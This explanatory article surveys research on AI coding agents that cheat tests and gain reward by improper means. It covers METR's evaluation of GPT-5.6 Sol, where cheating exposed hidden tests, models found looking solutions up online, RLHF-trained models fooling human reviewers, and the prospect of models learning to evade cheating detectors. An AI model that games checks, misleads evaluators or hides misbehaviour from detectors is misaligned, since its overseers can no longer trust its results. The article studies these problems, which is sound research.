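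*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how readily models exploit tests by altering coding tasks so that models can pass only by cheating. Leading models cheated often, and stronger models generally did so more. According to NIST, the US standards agency, some cheated in more than half of cases. These rates don't show how many passes on ordinary tasks are dishonest, because models can also pass those tasks honestly.

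*EvilGenie* (2025) reports reward hacking by all three proprietary coding agents it tested, even on the 145 problems with unambiguous specifications. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, however, the rate fell as capability rose. This is compatible with the *ImpossibleBench* result if stronger models have less need to cheat on problems they can solve. The paper doesn't rule out that reward hacking is only moving to harder tasks.

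Hidden tests are one way to detect the problem. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents visible tests of each feature and holds back tests of how the features work together. It calls the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". But *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking. The faulty median function, for example, passed three tests and failed the fourth, and its author could have forgotten about lists of even length.

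*Countdown-Code* therefore uses a monitor that examines each solution alongside both sets of tests, and counts only confirmed cases of cheating. It divides these by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests, not by all attempts. If 50 of 1,000 attempts pass and 20 of those are cheats, the rate is 40% rather than 2%. Dividing by all attempts would give a model that fails everything a cheating rate of zero. The *SpecBench* gap better measures how far a passing result overstates the quality of the work, but the confirmed rate is more useful for predicting whether further training will make the problem worse.

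Hidden tests don't detect when a system obtained a correct solution improperly. To find such cases, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation built an AI tool that searches transcripts of past evaluations. On 40 tasks from Cybench, a set of security challenges, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 found a solution online and one in which o3 did, but none for nine other models. Users of SWE-bench Verified have also caught agents looking up later versions of a project in its history. An agent that copies the developers' own fix submits a correct patch, which should pass the tests, but passing this way doesn't show that the agent can repair bugs.

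### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, shows how much cheating can affect a result. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Some of the cheating exposed information about hidden tests.

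| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Counting cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have completed those tasks honestly, which may be too harsh. Counting them as successes accepts the automated scorer's verdict without question. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

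METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The highest is the least credible because the tasks take people a day at most, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Other benchmark scores and the long-term trend also led METR to believe the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR cautions that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

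### Does training also make people easier to fool?

Models can also be trained on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually collect human ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If people approve some wrong answers, this training can make such answers more common.

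Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. For programming, they hired ten students with Python experience, who had up to ten minutes to judge each program and could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem. For questions about long passages of text, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. In both tasks, evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

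| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong acceptances before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simple tests per problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Reading, predicted judgments of answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, predicted general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Training barely improved correctness, but on programming the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, and their overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to guessing. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort. The wrong programs were harder to read after training and often passed every test the students wrote.

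In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train directly on human approval, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the two-test reward correlated with human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.59 against 0.63). The result therefore shows that optimising against a weak automated check can also fool people who rely on similar checks, but not that people are easier to fool than a test suite.

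Wen and colleagues also trained models on the full definition of correctness, which for programming meant passing every test. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than with the weaker rewards. This suggests that flaws in the reward caused much of the damage. But the experiment can't show whether the models learned to exploit gaps in the full test suite, because that suite also determined which programs counted as correct.

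### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the reading experiments. The software cut off the passages so early that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that supplied the reward didn't see the passage, so training could reward arguments for being persuasive but had little way to reward them for being correct. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, but their paper doesn't mention this.

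Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading experiments with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. With training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% instead of stagnating. When they left out part of the text again but kept the other changes, the model learned little but didn't repeat the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

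Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, so the increase from 29.6% to 47.9% has been neither replicated nor refuted. They found that the software cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited solutions to 384 tokens (short pieces of text), which might have encouraged dense, unreadable code. The result also comes from only ten students and a small model, and the rise in the evaluators' error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training.

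### Which faults can developers repair?

Optimisation affects each kind of check differently, and so does the discovery of a fault.

| Check | Effect of optimisation | After someone finds a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tests | Solutions may fit the known inputs and fail on others | A new test removes that fault permanently |
| Hidden tests | Selection still favours wrong solutions that pass, and details may leak | A new test works, as long as it stays hidden |
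| Model grader | Training can find text that the grader wrongly approves | A new prompt or retraining may help, but the fault can return in another form |
| Proof kernel | Ordinary search is safe, but a deliberate search may find a bug | A correction is permanent, and anyone can recheck old proofs |
| People | Wrong work may become more convincing | Training and more time may help, but other reviewers can repeat the mistake |

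Hiding the tests prevents a model from fitting its solution to particular inputs, but the model can still benefit from many attempts. In the worked example, the system only needed to learn whether each attempt had passed. Hidden tests measure correctness most reliably when developers use them once, at the end, and don't select or train on the results.

A single error rate can be misleading. A proof-checking kernel's wrong-acceptance rate is close to zero for ordinary proofs, but it can be 100% for proofs written to exploit an uncorrected bug, as in the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

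Test suites and rule-based answer matchers can similarly be repaired. Developers can describe the fault exactly, correct it, and run the new version on all the old submissions. NIST recommends closing loopholes in tasks, stating the rules clearly in prompts, and reviewing transcripts. But each repair removes only a known fault, and a system that keeps training against the check may find another.

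Faults in model graders and people are harder to remove because nobody can list all the inputs that mislead them. Developers can at least rerun a new version of a grader on old work. People can notice that something is wrong without being told what to look for. A human marker would have stopped accepting the gibberish that one model learned to submit to an answer matcher. This ability helps least with errors like those in the programming experiment, where wrong programs looked plausible and passed the reviewers' own tests.

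Repairs also make later measurements harder to interpret. If developers train models against a cheating detector, the detected rate may fall because the models cheat less or because they hide it better. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was discovered, because this suggested OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. But METR could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.
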